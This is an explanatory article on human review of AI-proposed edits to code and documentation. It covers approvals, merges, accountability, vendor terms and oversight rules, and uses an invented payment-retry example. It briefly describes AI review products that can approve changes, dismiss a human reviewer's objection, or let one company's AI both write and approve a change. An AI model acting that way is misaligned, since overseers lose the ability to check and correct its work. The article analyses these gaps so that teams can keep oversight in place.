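# Human review of AI-proposed edits to code and documentation

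## How an AI-proposed edit becomes an accepted change

In human review of AI-proposed edits, an AI system writes a change to a program or its documentation, and the change takes effect only if it is accepted, usually by a person. The practice grew out of code review, in which programmers read one another's changes before those changes reach users, and it keeps most of the same tools and vocabulary. The proposals now often come from a coding agent, an AI system that reads a repository (the store of a project's files and their history), changes files, runs commands and submits the result for review. AIDev, a dataset that many researchers use, contains 932,791 such proposals from 116,211 repositories, according to *VeeReview* (2026).

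### One change, from task to release

In this invented example, an online shop uses software called a payment client to send each card charge to an outside payment provider. If the provider does not respond within ten seconds, the client sends the request again, up to three times. On busy evenings the provider is slow and orders fail. Hanna, a developer at the shop, asks a coding agent to raise the retry limit from three to five and update the manual page that describes it.

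The agent searches the repository, finds the setting and the manual page, and changes both. Its work appears as a diff, the display of exactly which lines a proposal adds, removes or changes:

```diff
- MAX_RETRIES = 3
+ MAX_RETRIES = 5

- If the provider does not answer, the client retries up to three times.
+ If the provider does not answer, the client retries up to five times.
```

Two important issues lie outside those four lines. The same manual page includes, further down, a promise that no customer waits longer than 40 seconds. This was correct for one attempt and three retries, but with five retries the wait can reach 60 seconds. Also, a slow provider may already have charged the customer when the client stops waiting, so each retry risks a second charge unless the provider recognises the repeated request.

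The agent now opens a pull request, a proposal to change the repository that packages the diff with a description, discussion and record of approvals. Google's engineers call this a changelist and most open-source projects call it a patch, according to *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022). The agent also writes the description, so a reviewer who starts there is reading the agent's account of its own work. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical description from Anthropic's agent Claude Code, with a structured summary of the change's intent and scope and the phrase "Generated with Claude Code".

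Next, programs called automated tests run on each proposal and check whether the software still behaves as specified. One of the shop's tests connects the client to a stand-in provider that never responds, and checks that the client stops at its limit. That test passes, but the shop has no test for a provider that takes the payment and responds late.

Joel, from the payments team, is the code owner of the payment files, so the repository requires his approval for any change to them. He opens the diff and perhaps also the comments of an automated reviewer, an AI system that comments on proposed changes and in some products may approve them. On GitHub, the largest host of such repositories, he ends his review by choosing to comment, approve or request changes, the three options listed on GitHub's help page *pull request reviews*. Joel approves, and someone then merges the pull request, which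 adds the change to the version that everyone at the shop shares. Customers get the fifth retry only after a release, when the shop puts that version on its servers.

*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026), a study of vendors' documentation for four coding agents, divides the same route into nine events: task assignment, plan approval, authorship, opening the pull request, checks, review, approval, merge and deployment. The shop skipped plan approval, the step where an agent describes what it intends to do before it edits any files. Two of the four tools can make the agent wait at that step until a person approves the plan, but only in a mode that the person has to choose.

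### What a person sees, and when

A pull request is only one form an AI-proposed edit can take. The forms differ in how much of the change a person sees and when.

| Form | What the person sees | When | What a rejection leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion in the editor | A few words or lines at the cursor | While typing | Nothing in the repository |
| Suggested change inside a review | New text for particular lines, beside the old | During review of an existing proposal | A comment in the discussion |
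| Pull request from an agent | The whole diff, a description, test results | After the agent has finished | A closed pull request with its diff and discussion |
| Batch of pull requests | A list of titles and test results; a diff only on opening an item | After many runs have finished | One closed pull request per item |

If Hanna had edited the setting by hand, the AI system might have suggested the rest of the line, which she could accept by pressing a key. Joel would then receive the line under her name, usually with nothing to show which part the AI system wrote.

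The pull request's author often decides whether to accept a suggested change. The reviewer writes the exact replacement, and the author can apply it with one click, as GitHub's help page *giving reviews* explains. This mechanism is older than today's AI systems. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes how Critique, Google's internal review tool, already let ordinary program analysers propose edits that a developer could apply inside the tool.

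An agent's pull request presents all its changes at once, and there may be many of them. Watanabe and colleagues sorted samples of merged pull requests by purpose and found that 39.9% of those from Claude Code served more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of those people had written without it. Hanna's pull request also serves more than one, since it changes both the code and the manual, and judging each takes different knowledge.

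Suppose the shop has thirty services, each with its own copy of the payment client, and the agent opens thirty pull requests. Joel can read one diff and treat it as a sample of the rest. That may be reasonable if the thirty diffs are identical, but he can only know that by opening them all or having a program compare them.

### Approving an action and approving an edit

While the agent works, it may stop to ask Hanna for permission to run a command or install a package. If she agrees, it does so on her machine immediately. She is approving the command before it has produced a result, and her approval doesn't cover the text that the agent will later propose. Farrag and Saber report that Claude Code shows such prompts by default before commands that modify the system, and that users can remove them by choosing a more autonomous mode. On several of its plans, Claude Code now starts in a mode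 where a second model reviews the actions instead of the user.

GitHub also has a button for approving workflow runs, which is easy to confuse with approval of the change. By default, GitHub does not run a repository's automated workflows, including tests, on a pull request from its own agent until a user with write access clicks this button. GitHub advises users to read the code first, but they can click without doing so. Devin, another coding agent, shows an approval prompt before it deploys to its hosted service. People at the shop could therefore press "approve" four times in one afternoon, for a command, a test run, a change and a release, but only the approval of the change is a judgment on the diff.

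### Accepting, editing, rejecting

Joel's approval only adds a mark to the pull request. Merging the pull request then applies the edit. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) identifies the wait between these two steps as one of two main delays in code review and suggests merging automatically on acceptance.

On GitHub, a pull request with auto-merge enabled is merged as soon as the required reviews and tests are complete, which may be hours after someone approved it. Farrag and Saber point out that new changes from anyone with write access, including agents, do not turn auto-merge off. Teams can set GitHub to cancel an approval when the text changes, or to require approval from someone other than the last person to push a change. A team that has enabled neither setting can merge text that differs from what the approver read.

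After a change is accepted, the record contains the merged change, the names attached to it, and Joel's approval. For GitHub's agent, it lists the agent as author and Hanna as co-author. It does not show how closely Joel looked at the change, and what his approval proves about responsibility is a separate question.

Editing means accepting the proposal in a different form. Joel requests changes and the agent revises, or Joel corrects the lines himself. The pull request keeps both versions, but many teams compress a pull request into a single entry in the shared history when they merge it. The correction then remains only on the pull request's page.

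Closing the pull request without merging it rejects the edit. The shared version stays the same, and the diff and discussion remain available to anyone who later wants to know why the edit was rejected.

Watanabe and colleagues followed 567 Claude Code pull requests from the tool's first two months, February to April 2025. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of similar pull requests written without the agent. Of the merged Claude Code pull requests, 54.9% were accepted without revision, close to the 58.5% for the comparison group. When revision was necessary, it most often fixed bugs (47.7% of cases), and in 29.0% of cases it changed documentation. The comparison pull requests came from the same developers' accounts, so the person who ran the agent may well have discarded its worst work before any reviewer saw it.

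Acceptance rates since then have varied widely by tool. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports average rates of 45% for GitHub's Copilot and 83% for OpenAI's Codex, with documentation changes accepted more often than functional code. All of these figures count reviewers' decisions, so the accepted changes may include some that are wrong.

### What review achieved before agents

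Code review began with long meetings in which a group went through a program line by line, a process Fagan formalised in 1976 as the code inspection. Inspections found defects but took so much time that most organisations settled on having a colleague read the diff in a review tool when it suits them.

Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, compared what people at Microsoft wanted from this lighter review with what they got. Of 873 programmers, 44% ranked finding defects as their first reason for reviewing. The researchers then sorted 570 comments from 200 review discussions. They found that 78 comments, or 14%, concerned defects, and 65 of those were about logic errors, mostly simple ones. Another 29% concerned improvements, such as making code more readable or removing unused lines. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), in *Code Reviews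 Do Not Find Bugs*, put possible defects at about 15% of comments and maintainability at half or more. Both papers describe Microsoft, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

The title of that second paper claims too much. As the blog Entropic Thoughts points out in *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs*, the share of comments that concern defects doesn't show what share of defects reviewers find. If Joel leaves nine remarks on wording and one on double charges, only a tenth of his comments concern defects, but he has still stopped the fault that would have cost customers money. Judging review requires the catch rate, the share of defective proposals that reviewers stop, which can't be calculated from counts of comments. There is indirect evidence that review matters. Farrag and Saber cite work by McIntosh and colleagues on three open-source projects, in which components whose changes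 had little review participation had more defects after release. This correlation is consistent with review reducing defects, though it doesn't prove it.

Both Microsoft papers also suggest that reviewers may miss things because they don't know the code well. The main difficulty programmers reported to Bacchelli and Bird was understanding the change, and 91% took longer over unfamiliar files. Czerwonka and colleagues found that change authors judged only 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, and about 67% by the reviewer's third review of it.

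The process was lighter still at Google. Sadowski and colleagues analysed about nine million changes from 2014 to 2016. The median change touched 24 lines and had one reviewer, and 70% of changes went into the codebase less than 24 hours after the author sent them for review. Most received no comment beyond the approval. Silent approval, a human approval with no written comment, was therefore routine at a well-run company long before coding agents. Reviewers may or may not have read these changes carefully, but silent approval may have been enough for a 24-line change from a known colleague.

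Bots were opening pull requests before AI agents did. Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating the outside packages a project depends on, had its first pull request merged in April 2017, according to GitHub's *One million Dependabot pull requests merged*. When a package is found to have a security hole, the bot proposes the repaired version. *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests* (Alfadel, Costa and colleagues, 2021) examined 13,003 of these proposals in 2,904 JavaScript projects. Maintainers merged 65%, typically within a day, and rarely refused the rest. In about half of the unmerged cases, a newer update had replaced the old one, and in another 30% someone had already made the update by hand. Failing tests explained 3.2% of the unmerged cases.

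That rate is for security fixes in selected, active projects. In early 2026, the open index Ecosyste.ms listed 7.7 million Dependabot pull requests of all kinds, of which 12% had been merged. Many of those are routine version bumps, and *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022) found that even with Dependabot, developers were still suspicious of updates and tired of its notifications.

When a bot makes only one kind of change, a team can decide once how to handle it. Some teams let every minor update merge automatically if the tests pass, without anyone reading the diff. Such a rule is much harder to write for a coding agent, which may change a retry limit in one edit and the login page in the next.

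### What people expect an approval to provide

Teams expect an approval to show that someone other than the author has looked for faults, and to identify who is responsible. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) describes review as a long-standing way of distributing responsibility within a team. Several of the 100 developers surveyed for the paper expected people to keep that responsibility when AI systems write the code.

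The remaining expectation is shared knowledge. This was close to the original purpose of review at Google, where an early employee told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced it mainly to make developers write code that others could understand. Review also meant that more than one person would know each part of the system. A human author usually understands the change, so one person already knows it before review. When an agent writes the change, there may be no such person. Hanna knows that she asked for five retries, but whether anyone at the shop knows what the client now does when the provider responds late depends on what she and Joel read.

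## Deciding who answers for an accepted change

Joel approved the payment change, although he may not know what the client does when the provider responds late. If a customer pays twice as a result, the shop will want to know who is responsible, which can mean who produced the faulty text, who had the duty to check it, who must explain the failure, or who bears the loss.

*It Is Not My Code Anymore* (Camargo, 2026) uses a hypothetical failure to separate such questions. A developer asks a model for a new feature, and the model's code contains the expression `1 / 0`, which stops the program with an error when it runs. The developer skims the diff and approves it. Later, a student tries to enrol, the program reaches the expression, and the enrolment fails.

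### One failure, four answers

The model produced the expression. Camargo argues that reviewing it did not make the developer its author, because a review affects only whether the code is released.

The developer had a duty to check the change because they were asked to approve it. Others may have shared that duty. A single test of enrolment would probably have hit the error, so whoever decided what to test before a release is partly responsible too.

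Explaining the failure is another separate duty. The developer can describe what they looked at, but the student has never dealt with the developer and will expect an explanation from the institution that runs the service. The student is also the first to bear the loss, which lasts until the institution repairs the program and corrects the enrolment.

The model can fill only the first of these four roles. Camargo argues that holding someone responsible requires a relevant contribution, a duty that applied to it, and evidence connecting the two. The people who prepared the model's training data helped cause the failure, but it is hard to name a duty they had towards this student. A team that says "we co-created it" has not answered any of the four questions.

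Developers seem to separate authorship from accountability without much trouble. Camargo cites an experiment by Seo, Deldari and Mentis in which 30 participants felt less ownership of the code as the AI's share grew, but their willingness to answer for it in production stayed fairly stable. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, surveyed 242 people in August and September 2026. Users and non-users of coding agents agreed almost unanimously that developers must be held accountable for an agent's mistakes. The respondents came from the researchers' own networks and from LinkedIn groups, so they don't represent the profession. Their agreement also doesn't show whether a given reviewer was in a position to check the agent's work.

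### When an approval makes someone answerable

Many teams reason that a person is responsible for a change because a person approved it. This reasoning depends on four premises that usually go unstated.

1. The approver had the authority to stop the change.
2. The approver could understand it.
3. The approver had the time to do so.
4. The approver could refuse without a penalty.

If all four conditions hold, approving was a free and informed choice, and the approver answers for it. They may well hold in Camargo's example. Any programmer who reads `1 / 0` will recognise the division by zero, so if the developer also had the time and the freedom to refuse, skimming was a plain failure of duty. Even then, the argument makes the developer responsible only for the check, not for writing the expression or for providing the student with a working service.

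Joel's approval is compulsory at the shop, but many repositories have no such rule. Farrag and Saber found fifteen controls across the four coding tools and GitHub that hold work back until a check takes place. The vendors say a customer can switch on, switch off or get permission to bypass thirteen of them. For instance, GitHub's branch restrictions do not apply to administrators by default. If an administrator merges the change over Joel's objection, the decision is the administrator's, and Joel has done what he could.

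Joel can see from the diff that a 3 has become a 5, but not whether the payment provider recognises a repeated request. If he has no way to find out, he can refuse the change or write that he checked only the number. If he approves without saying so, he is responsible for vouching for something he didn't know. The person who sent a payment change to a reviewer without access to the provider's documentation shares the blame for the double charge.

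**Time.** Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) base their argument in *The Responsibility Vacuum* on the limits of reviewers' time. G is the rate at which changes arrive for approval, and H is the rate at which a reviewer can properly check them. The reviewer can understand each change as long as G does not exceed H. Agents working in parallel can raise G almost without limit, but H grows at best in proportion to the number of reviewers. Suppose the agent opens its thirty payment-client pull requests in one day, and each needs twenty minutes of careful reading. Joel would need ten hours to review them all, but he has only two.

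Romanchuk and Bondar argue that review stops working as a check once the rate at which changes are generated (G) passes some multiple, τ, of the human capacity to review them (H). Reviewers then rely on substitutes such as passed tests, which Romanchuk and Bondar call "ritual review". A plainer name is nominal approval, because the reviewer hasn't done the checking that colleagues assume the approval certifies.

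The term "responsibility vacuum" describes a situation in which a decision has been made, but nobody has both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. After a failure, Joel would point to the passed tests. An investigator who looked beyond the tests might find only the agent's own report that it had finished.

The paper is a conceptual argument without data. Romanchuk and Bondar don't estimate τ, and they assert the sudden collapse without showing it. Review might just as well decline gradually, with a reviewer who has half the time catching somewhat fewer faults. The argument also needs Joel to keep approving. If he may read six pull requests and leave twenty-four waiting, the shop has a queue but no vacuum. Romanchuk and Bondar do list the needed condition among their assumptions, which is that the organisation pressures people to favour speed over depth of checking.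 So the shortage of time makes an approval meaningless only where refusing, or merely waiting, has bad consequences for the reviewer.

**Freedom to refuse.** Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes what happens to a reviewer in that position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is the person nearest to an automated system's failure, who takes the blame despite having had little control over it. The pull request shows that Joel approved the change, but not who set the day's target. Farrag and Saber add that in coding tools the limits on that person's control often come from the settings, however attentive or skilled the person is. One such setting is auto-merge, which can use Joel's approval to release text he never saw.

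Elish's idea and the responsibility vacuum both apply to the same afternoon at the shop. Nobody was in a position to answer for the thirty changes, but the shop may still blame Joel for them.

### Answering for work that nobody read

Managers already answer for letters they didn't write and meals they didn't taste, and a person or firm could answer for unread code in the same way. Romanchuk and Bondar leave room for this in the three ways they see out of the responsibility vacuum: limit the number of changes to what people can check, appoint someone who owns the results of a whole batch or system, or let automated systems decide and treat the results as the organisation's liability. They expect the last option to need legal frameworks that hardly exist yet.

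The reply is sound but incomplete. Whoever decided that one reviewer should handle thirty changes in a day had the authority to do so and could easily understand what it meant. That person therefore answers for that decision, regardless of what Joel read.

But the reply works only if the manager accepts the duty by name before anything fails. Otherwise the firm will pick someone to blame afterwards, and the approver is the easiest person to find. The manager also needs control over what creates the risk, which means being able to set the number of proposals and the agent's permissions, and to stop everything.

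Camargo points out that a manager who reads one output learns only about that output. To judge the process that produced it, the manager needs results from repeated runs, and a new model or configuration can change the process even when the task stays the same. Sampling can work for thirty copies of one change, but it is much less informative for thirty unrelated changes, because programs from the same generator can still differ from one another.

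The comparison with managers is imperfect because a manager can ask an employee to explain a mistake, and the employee has a job and a reputation to lose. An agent may leave a log of its session, but it has nothing at stake. A manager who accepts responsibility for an agent's work without reading it can promise that someone will repair a fault and pay for it, but there may be nobody who can explain why a particular line is there until someone reads it.

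### What the vendors' terms settle

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared the terms of service and related policies of nine AI coding tools, using fourteen documents current in February 2026. In all nine cases, the vendor gives users the rights to the output and makes them responsible for whether it is correct and lawful.

OpenAI's terms require users to evaluate output for accuracy and use human review where appropriate. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, customers use the service at their own risk, and the company's total liability is capped at $100 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater. Replit and Cursor require users to cover the vendor's losses from certain claims. OpenAI covers some of its business customers' losses, but not if they disabled or ignored the relevant citation, filtering or safety features.

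Treude observes that these terms treat an agent's actions as an extension of the user's intent, however many steps the agent took by itself. That made sense when the tool completed a line at the cursor and the user saw every word, but it fits less well when an agent changes twenty files overnight. Developers may not even know about their obligation under the terms, since it rarely appears in the products after sign-up.

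So if the retry change charges customers twice, the shop shouldn't count on recovering the money from the agent's vendor. The vendor's terms divide responsibility only between the vendor and its customer, which is normally the firm. The firm decides how to divide responsibility among Hanna, Joel and their managers, and the shop's customers never signed the vendor's terms.

### Where the terms and the products part ways

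Treude suggested tying responsibility to particular events in the workflow, and Farrag and Saber took up the suggestion. The second version of their paper, from September 2026, has not been through peer review. They archived 121 documents: the product documentation for GitHub's Copilot agent, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, GitHub's own controls on changes, and eighteen policy documents from seven vendors. For each of the nine events between assigning a task and deploying the result, they looked up five things:

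- authority: who may act;
- execution: who acted, and under whose name;
- verification: who must check, and whether anything forces the check;
- consequence: whom the terms make responsible;
- record: what trace remains.

They then searched the policy documents for the names of the nine events and found none used in its workflow sense. The documents cover "output" as a whole, so a team can't learn from them who must read a change before it merges.

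Even the general duty to check depends on which contract applies. GitHub's terms for individual users require them to review, test and validate output before using it. Farrag and Saber searched three documents that cover customers with volume licences, who are the most likely to run agents at scale, and found no such express duty. They acknowledge that these customers may still have a duty under general law.

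Cursor has the sharpest mismatch between terms and product. Clause 1.4 of its terms makes the user responsible for evaluating any suggestion and for all risks of using it. Cursor also documents a product, PR Routing & Approval, that scores the risk of a pull request, applies criteria the customer configured earlier, and approves the request if the score is low enough. The product therefore does an evaluation that the terms assign to the user. Farrag and Saber object that the resulting approval looks the same whether a person or the product formed the judgment, so nobody can tell from it whether the user did any evaluating. They don't call the arrangement a contradiction, since a customer can stay responsible for a job after delegating it.

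Two of the four tools require a person at the merge, one lets an agent approve it, and one only gives advice.

| Tool | What its documentation provides at merge | Express duty to check in the vendor's terms |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's Copilot agent | The agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request | Yes for individuals, none found for volume licences |
| Claude Code | In auto mode, it blocks the merge of a pull request that no human has approved until a person retries it; outside that mode, advice only | Yes |
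| Cursor | An agent may approve below a risk threshold that the customer sets | Yes |
| Devin | A recommendation that a human review the change | None found |

GitHub's position is a little less strict than it looks, because a separate feature lets a user tell a Copilot session to merge a pull request as soon as the repository's rules allow it.

Farrag and Saber's main finding is that none of the 36 combinations of tool and event has a documented record that would show the user did the checking the terms demand. GitHub's audit log registers that someone submitted a review, but it has no field for whether the review approved the change or what the reviewer assessed. The log keeps these entries for 180 days. Farrag and Saber conclude that seven months after a merge, nobody could establish from the published record who endorsed the change and on what basis. This overstates the problem, because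 the pull request's own page still shows who approved the change. However, neither the page nor the log shows the basis for the approval unless the reviewer wrote it down.

A second coder, working blind, matched 23 of the first author's 25 decisions about which controls force a check and who performs it. But of eight earlier claims that a vendor's documentation lacked something, later readers refuted five by finding the relevant page. Farrag and Saber ask readers to weigh their finding about records, which is also a claim of absence, against that rate. They studied only documents, so a team may keep better records than its vendor describes.

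Reading a diff leaves no natural trace, and a compulsory box marked "I have read this" would be a worthless record, because it would prove only that someone ticked it. A sentence from Joel on what happens when the provider responds late would be more useful, because a colleague could compare it with the code.

### Approvals that no person gives

When Farrag and Saber collected documentation from four vendors in August 2026, only Cursor's described a product that approves changes. Sixteen days later, GitHub announced that administrators can let Copilot submit approvals that count towards the number a repository requires (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain file paths, and new commits cancel a Copilot approval as they would a person's.

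When a team lets a dependency bot merge minor updates by a fixed rule, a person can predict which updates the bot will merge. Cursor's product instead assesses the content of each change, and the customer sets only the highest level of risk the product may approve. According to Cursor's documentation, the product does not replace a full code review, and it withholds approval if an AI reviewer has reported something that needs a person's attention.

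Nobody reads a change that such a product approves, so the four premises for answering for it have to apply to whoever set the threshold. That person had the authority and, presumably, the freedom to leave the feature off. They also needed little time, since they decided once. Their understanding is doubtful, because to answer for everything below the threshold they would need to know roughly which changes the product scores as low-risk and how often it is wrong. The retry change alters one number and one sentence, so a scoring system could easily rate it as harmless. The person who set the threshold would then have approved a possible double charge without hearing of it.

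A Cursor agent with approval rights can also dismiss reviews, so it could set aside an objection that Joel had raised. A team should know this before it grants those rights. Since late August, GitHub's Copilot has been able to review pull requests that bots open, including those from GitHub's own coding agent (GitHub, 2026). The September announcement doesn't make clear whether Copilot may also approve them. If it may, one company's AI systems could both write and approve a change. A shop can avoid this problem for its payment files by leaving them out of the paths that Copilot may approve.

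### Signing off a change

Open-source projects faced a version of this problem long before AI, because they accept code from strangers. Many use the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that contributors accept by adding a "Signed-off-by" line with their name. The Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)* reproduces the text, which has a copyright notice dated 2004 and 2006. The signer certifies that they wrote at least part of the contribution and may submit it under the project's licence, that it builds on earlier work with a suitable licence, or that they received it from someone who certified the same.

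The certificate concerns where the code came from. A developer could truthfully sign off code that always fails, such as `1 / 0`, because signing does not certify that the code works or that anyone tested it.

AI-written code makes even the statement about origin harder to sign. A person who typed one instruction may hesitate to certify that they created the result "in whole or in part". Treude quotes terms from OpenAI and Anthropic that assign to the user whatever rights the company has in the output, "if any". These terms help only somewhat, because they can't rule out a claim by someone else whose code the output resembles.

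The Linux kernel project has dealt with this by giving more responsibility to the person who signs. Under its *AI Coding Assistants* documentation, AI agents must not add a sign-off, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution. The kernel's maintainers reached consensus on such guidance at their 2025 summit, according to Levin's patch *docs*. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* reports that the guidance took effect with version 7.0.

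Contributors must also disclose AI help in an "Assisted-by" line. This line originally had to name the tool and the model version. Brauner (2026) shortens it to "Assisted-by: LLM" in *coding-assistants*, a patch from July, arguing that naming models gives their makers free advertising and adds little useful information. The patch also shows how the kernel separates roles. Brauner signed off as the submitter, other developers added three "Reviewed-by" lines, and Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, signed off too and passed the patch on.

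A company could easily copy this separation. The kernel's rule settles in advance who answers for an AI-assisted patch, so a submitter can't later blame the model. But it doesn't prove that the submitter read the code, since typing a sign-off is as quick as clicking an approval. Other projects' requirements for contributors who use AI belong in the discussion of what a proposal should contain.

### The EU's oversight duties

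The best-known legal rules on human oversight are in two articles of the European Union's AI Act, which Farrag and Saber summarise. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Article 26(2) requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

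Those requirements are similar to the premises about understanding and authority. A firm would fail to comply if it gave the job to someone who could not understand the system or could not intervene, no matter how many approvals that person gave.

However, the two articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the Act does not classify coding tools as high-risk in themselves. A company that uses an agent to edit its payment client has no duty under Article 14 or 26 merely because it uses the agent. If it used the agent to build a high-risk system, such as one that decides university admissions, it would have to meet the Act's requirements for that system, whether a person or the agent wrote the code.

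The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the National Law Review, has also postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover. Until those dates, and afterwards for ordinary software, firms have to decide for themselves who oversees what.

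### Named duties for the retry change

Suppose the shop makes those decisions before it merges Hanna's pull request. The example also involves Nadia from customer support, who looks after the manual, and Mira, who heads the engineering department.

| Duty | Who has it | What counts as doing it |
|---|---|---|
| Define the task and read the agent's whole result first | Hanna | A note in the pull request on what she checked herself |
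| Check the payment code | Joel | A written answer to whether a late response can lead to a second charge |
| Check the manual page | Nadia | Correcting the promised maximum wait from 40 to 60 seconds |
| Merge, watch the release and reverse it if necessary | Hanna | Watching the first busy evening, with the old limit ready to restore |
| Give reviewers time, accept refusals and control the approval settings | Mira | A limit on open proposals, and no automated approval for payment files |
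| Explain a failure to customers | Mira | An account based on what Hanna, Joel and Nadia wrote |
| Bear the loss | The shop | Refunds, whether or not anyone was at fault |

Hanna cannot take over Joel's part because GitHub prevents the person who asked its agent for a pull request from approving it. Farrag and Saber call this the clearest example they collected of a vendor deliberately building a boundary of accountability into its product. The table has no row for the agent because the pull request already records that it produced the text.

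Suppose the change goes out and a customer pays twice. The shop refunds the money without waiting to find out who made the mistake. If Joel wrote that the provider recognises repeated requests, and it doesn't, he has to explain how he reached that conclusion. If he wrote that he couldn't tell, and Mira told Hanna to merge anyway, Mira answers for the decision.

The thirty-service version needs one more entry. Joel reads six of the pull requests and declines the rest for lack of time. Mira can wait for him, or she can take ownership of the other twenty-four herself once a program confirms that their diffs are identical to the ones he read. She would also have to check whether all thirty services use the same payment provider, because the same lines could cause a double charge in one service and not in another. If Joel is away and nobody else in payments can stand in for him, the change has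 to wait.

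## Setting what a proposal must contain before anyone reviews it

Mira can give Joel more time and accept his refusals, but he still has to judge the retry change from what Hanna sends him. The diff looks the same whether or not the payment provider recognises repeated requests, so he can't tell from it whether the change is correct or a costly mistake. To find out, he would have to search the provider's documentation, ask Hanna what problem she was trying to solve, and perhaps write the missing test himself.

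*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam et al., 2026) defines reviewability as how far a pull request provides the context, evidence, limits on scope and accountable human involvement a reviewer needs to spend time on it productively. By this definition, a correct change can be unreviewable, and an unfinished change can be easier to review than a correct one if its author explains the aim and admits what is still uncertain.

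They call the work left over for the reviewer "reviewability debt". Joel has to do that work immediately, by searching and asking repeated questions, although Hanna could probably have answered most of them in a few minutes. A team that sets requirements in advance returns this work to the person who can do it with the least effort. Reviewers can also return an incomplete proposal before reading any code.

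### What reviewers say they need

Much of the evidence on what reviewers want comes from Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries. They emailed developers from open-source projects, including some where coding agents were active, and advertised the survey on LinkedIn. Of the respondents, 78.2% had reviewed at least ten pull requests they considered AI-written.

Respondents rated how likely they were to accept each of eight kinds of change without asking for more explanation, first from a human author and then from an AI system. All the changes had passed the automated tests. The table shows five of the eight.

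| Kind of change | Likely to accept from a human | Likely to accept from an AI system | People who rated the AI version lower | People who rated it higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation update | 85.4% | 66.9% | 120 | 33 |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% | 81 | 39 |
| Refactoring | 52.3% | 19.7% | 146 | 21 |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% | 129 | 23 |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% | 41 | 11 |

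The gap was largest for refactoring, which restructures code without changing what it does. This is plausible, because existing tests may miss accidental changes. For security-sensitive code, most people rated both versions the same, and hardly anyone would accept either without an explanation.

Rahman and colleagues treat these differences as upper bounds on the effect of AI authorship. The question about AI always came second, which invited a comparison, and its wording put more weight on human explanation. The respondents were volunteers, so people with strong opinions about AI may be over-represented. Above all, the respondents predicted their own behavior, and nobody observed them reviewing.

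*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same respondents' answers to questions about trust. Initially, 64.9% of respondents trusted the code in AI-written pull requests less than in human-written ones, 24.3% trusted it equally and 10.9% trusted it more. If part of a change was probably right but they couldn't verify it in time, 43.9% would block an AI-written change until someone resolved the doubt, while 19.4% would block a human-written one. Both papers use the same survey, so neither independently confirms the other.

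### Scope, intent and evidence

A pull request should have one purpose and include everything that purpose makes necessary. For Hanna, this means the new limit, the sentence about retries and the promise of a 40-second maximum wait. Leaving out the promise would shorten the diff but leave the manual wrong. Unrelated changes force the reviewer to work out which lines belong together. In the survey, 51.0% said they tend to postpone or skip a very large AI-written pull request that its author hasn't divided into clear parts.

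Dividing a change also has drawbacks. Each part has to work alone, and a reviewer who sees only one part may miss how it interacts with the others. An agent can split the change, but someone still has to check that the parts together make the intended change.

The description should also state which problem the change solves and what has to stay the same. A vague or generic description was the most common reason for postponing an AI-written pull request, selected by 64.9% of respondents. An agent can easily write "raises the retry limit from three to five" from the diff, but Joel can read the diff himself. He needs to know that orders fail on busy evenings so that he can ask whether more retries are the right remedy.

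Hanna has to supply this, since her instruction to the agent mentioned only the number. What she writes will also be useful later. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) lists the record of why a change was made and accepted as one of the five roles of a pull request. Some vendors propose preserving this record by saving the agent's entire session, including the prompts and the commands it ran. Treude and Baltes reviewed 22 documents that complained about losing such information, but none of the documents tested whether session records help reviewers find defects. A long transcript could easily give Joel more to read without answering his question.

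It is harder to specify what evidence a proposal must contain. Of the respondents, 66.5% want the tests to pass before they start reviewing an AI-written pull request, but many would not be convinced to approve it by passing tests. When Rahman and colleagues asked what most often convinces a reviewer to approve, 41.0% chose tests of the risky behaviour for human-written changes, compared with 23.8% for AI-written ones. The share who rely on their own reasoning through the critical cases was 28.5% for human-written changes and 55.2% for AI-written ones. Yet more respondents would run or inspect tests for AI-written code than for human-written code. They seem to use tests to investigate a change without accepting a pass as sufficient proof. This is sensible when one agent has written both the code and its tests, because it can build the same wrong assumption into both.

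The evidence should therefore match what could go wrong. Respondents asked for this in a third of the 171 usable suggestions for team rules. One wanted AI-written database changes to come with the database's plan for running the query, the size of the table and a note on how to undo the change. For the retry limit, the useful evidence would be a test in which the provider takes the payment but responds late.

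Setting up that trial could take Hanna longer than the edit. That much time is reasonable for a payment change but wasteful for a spelling correction, so a team shouldn't require the same evidence for both. If it does, people will soon fill in the form without thinking.

### Someone to ask and someone to maintain it

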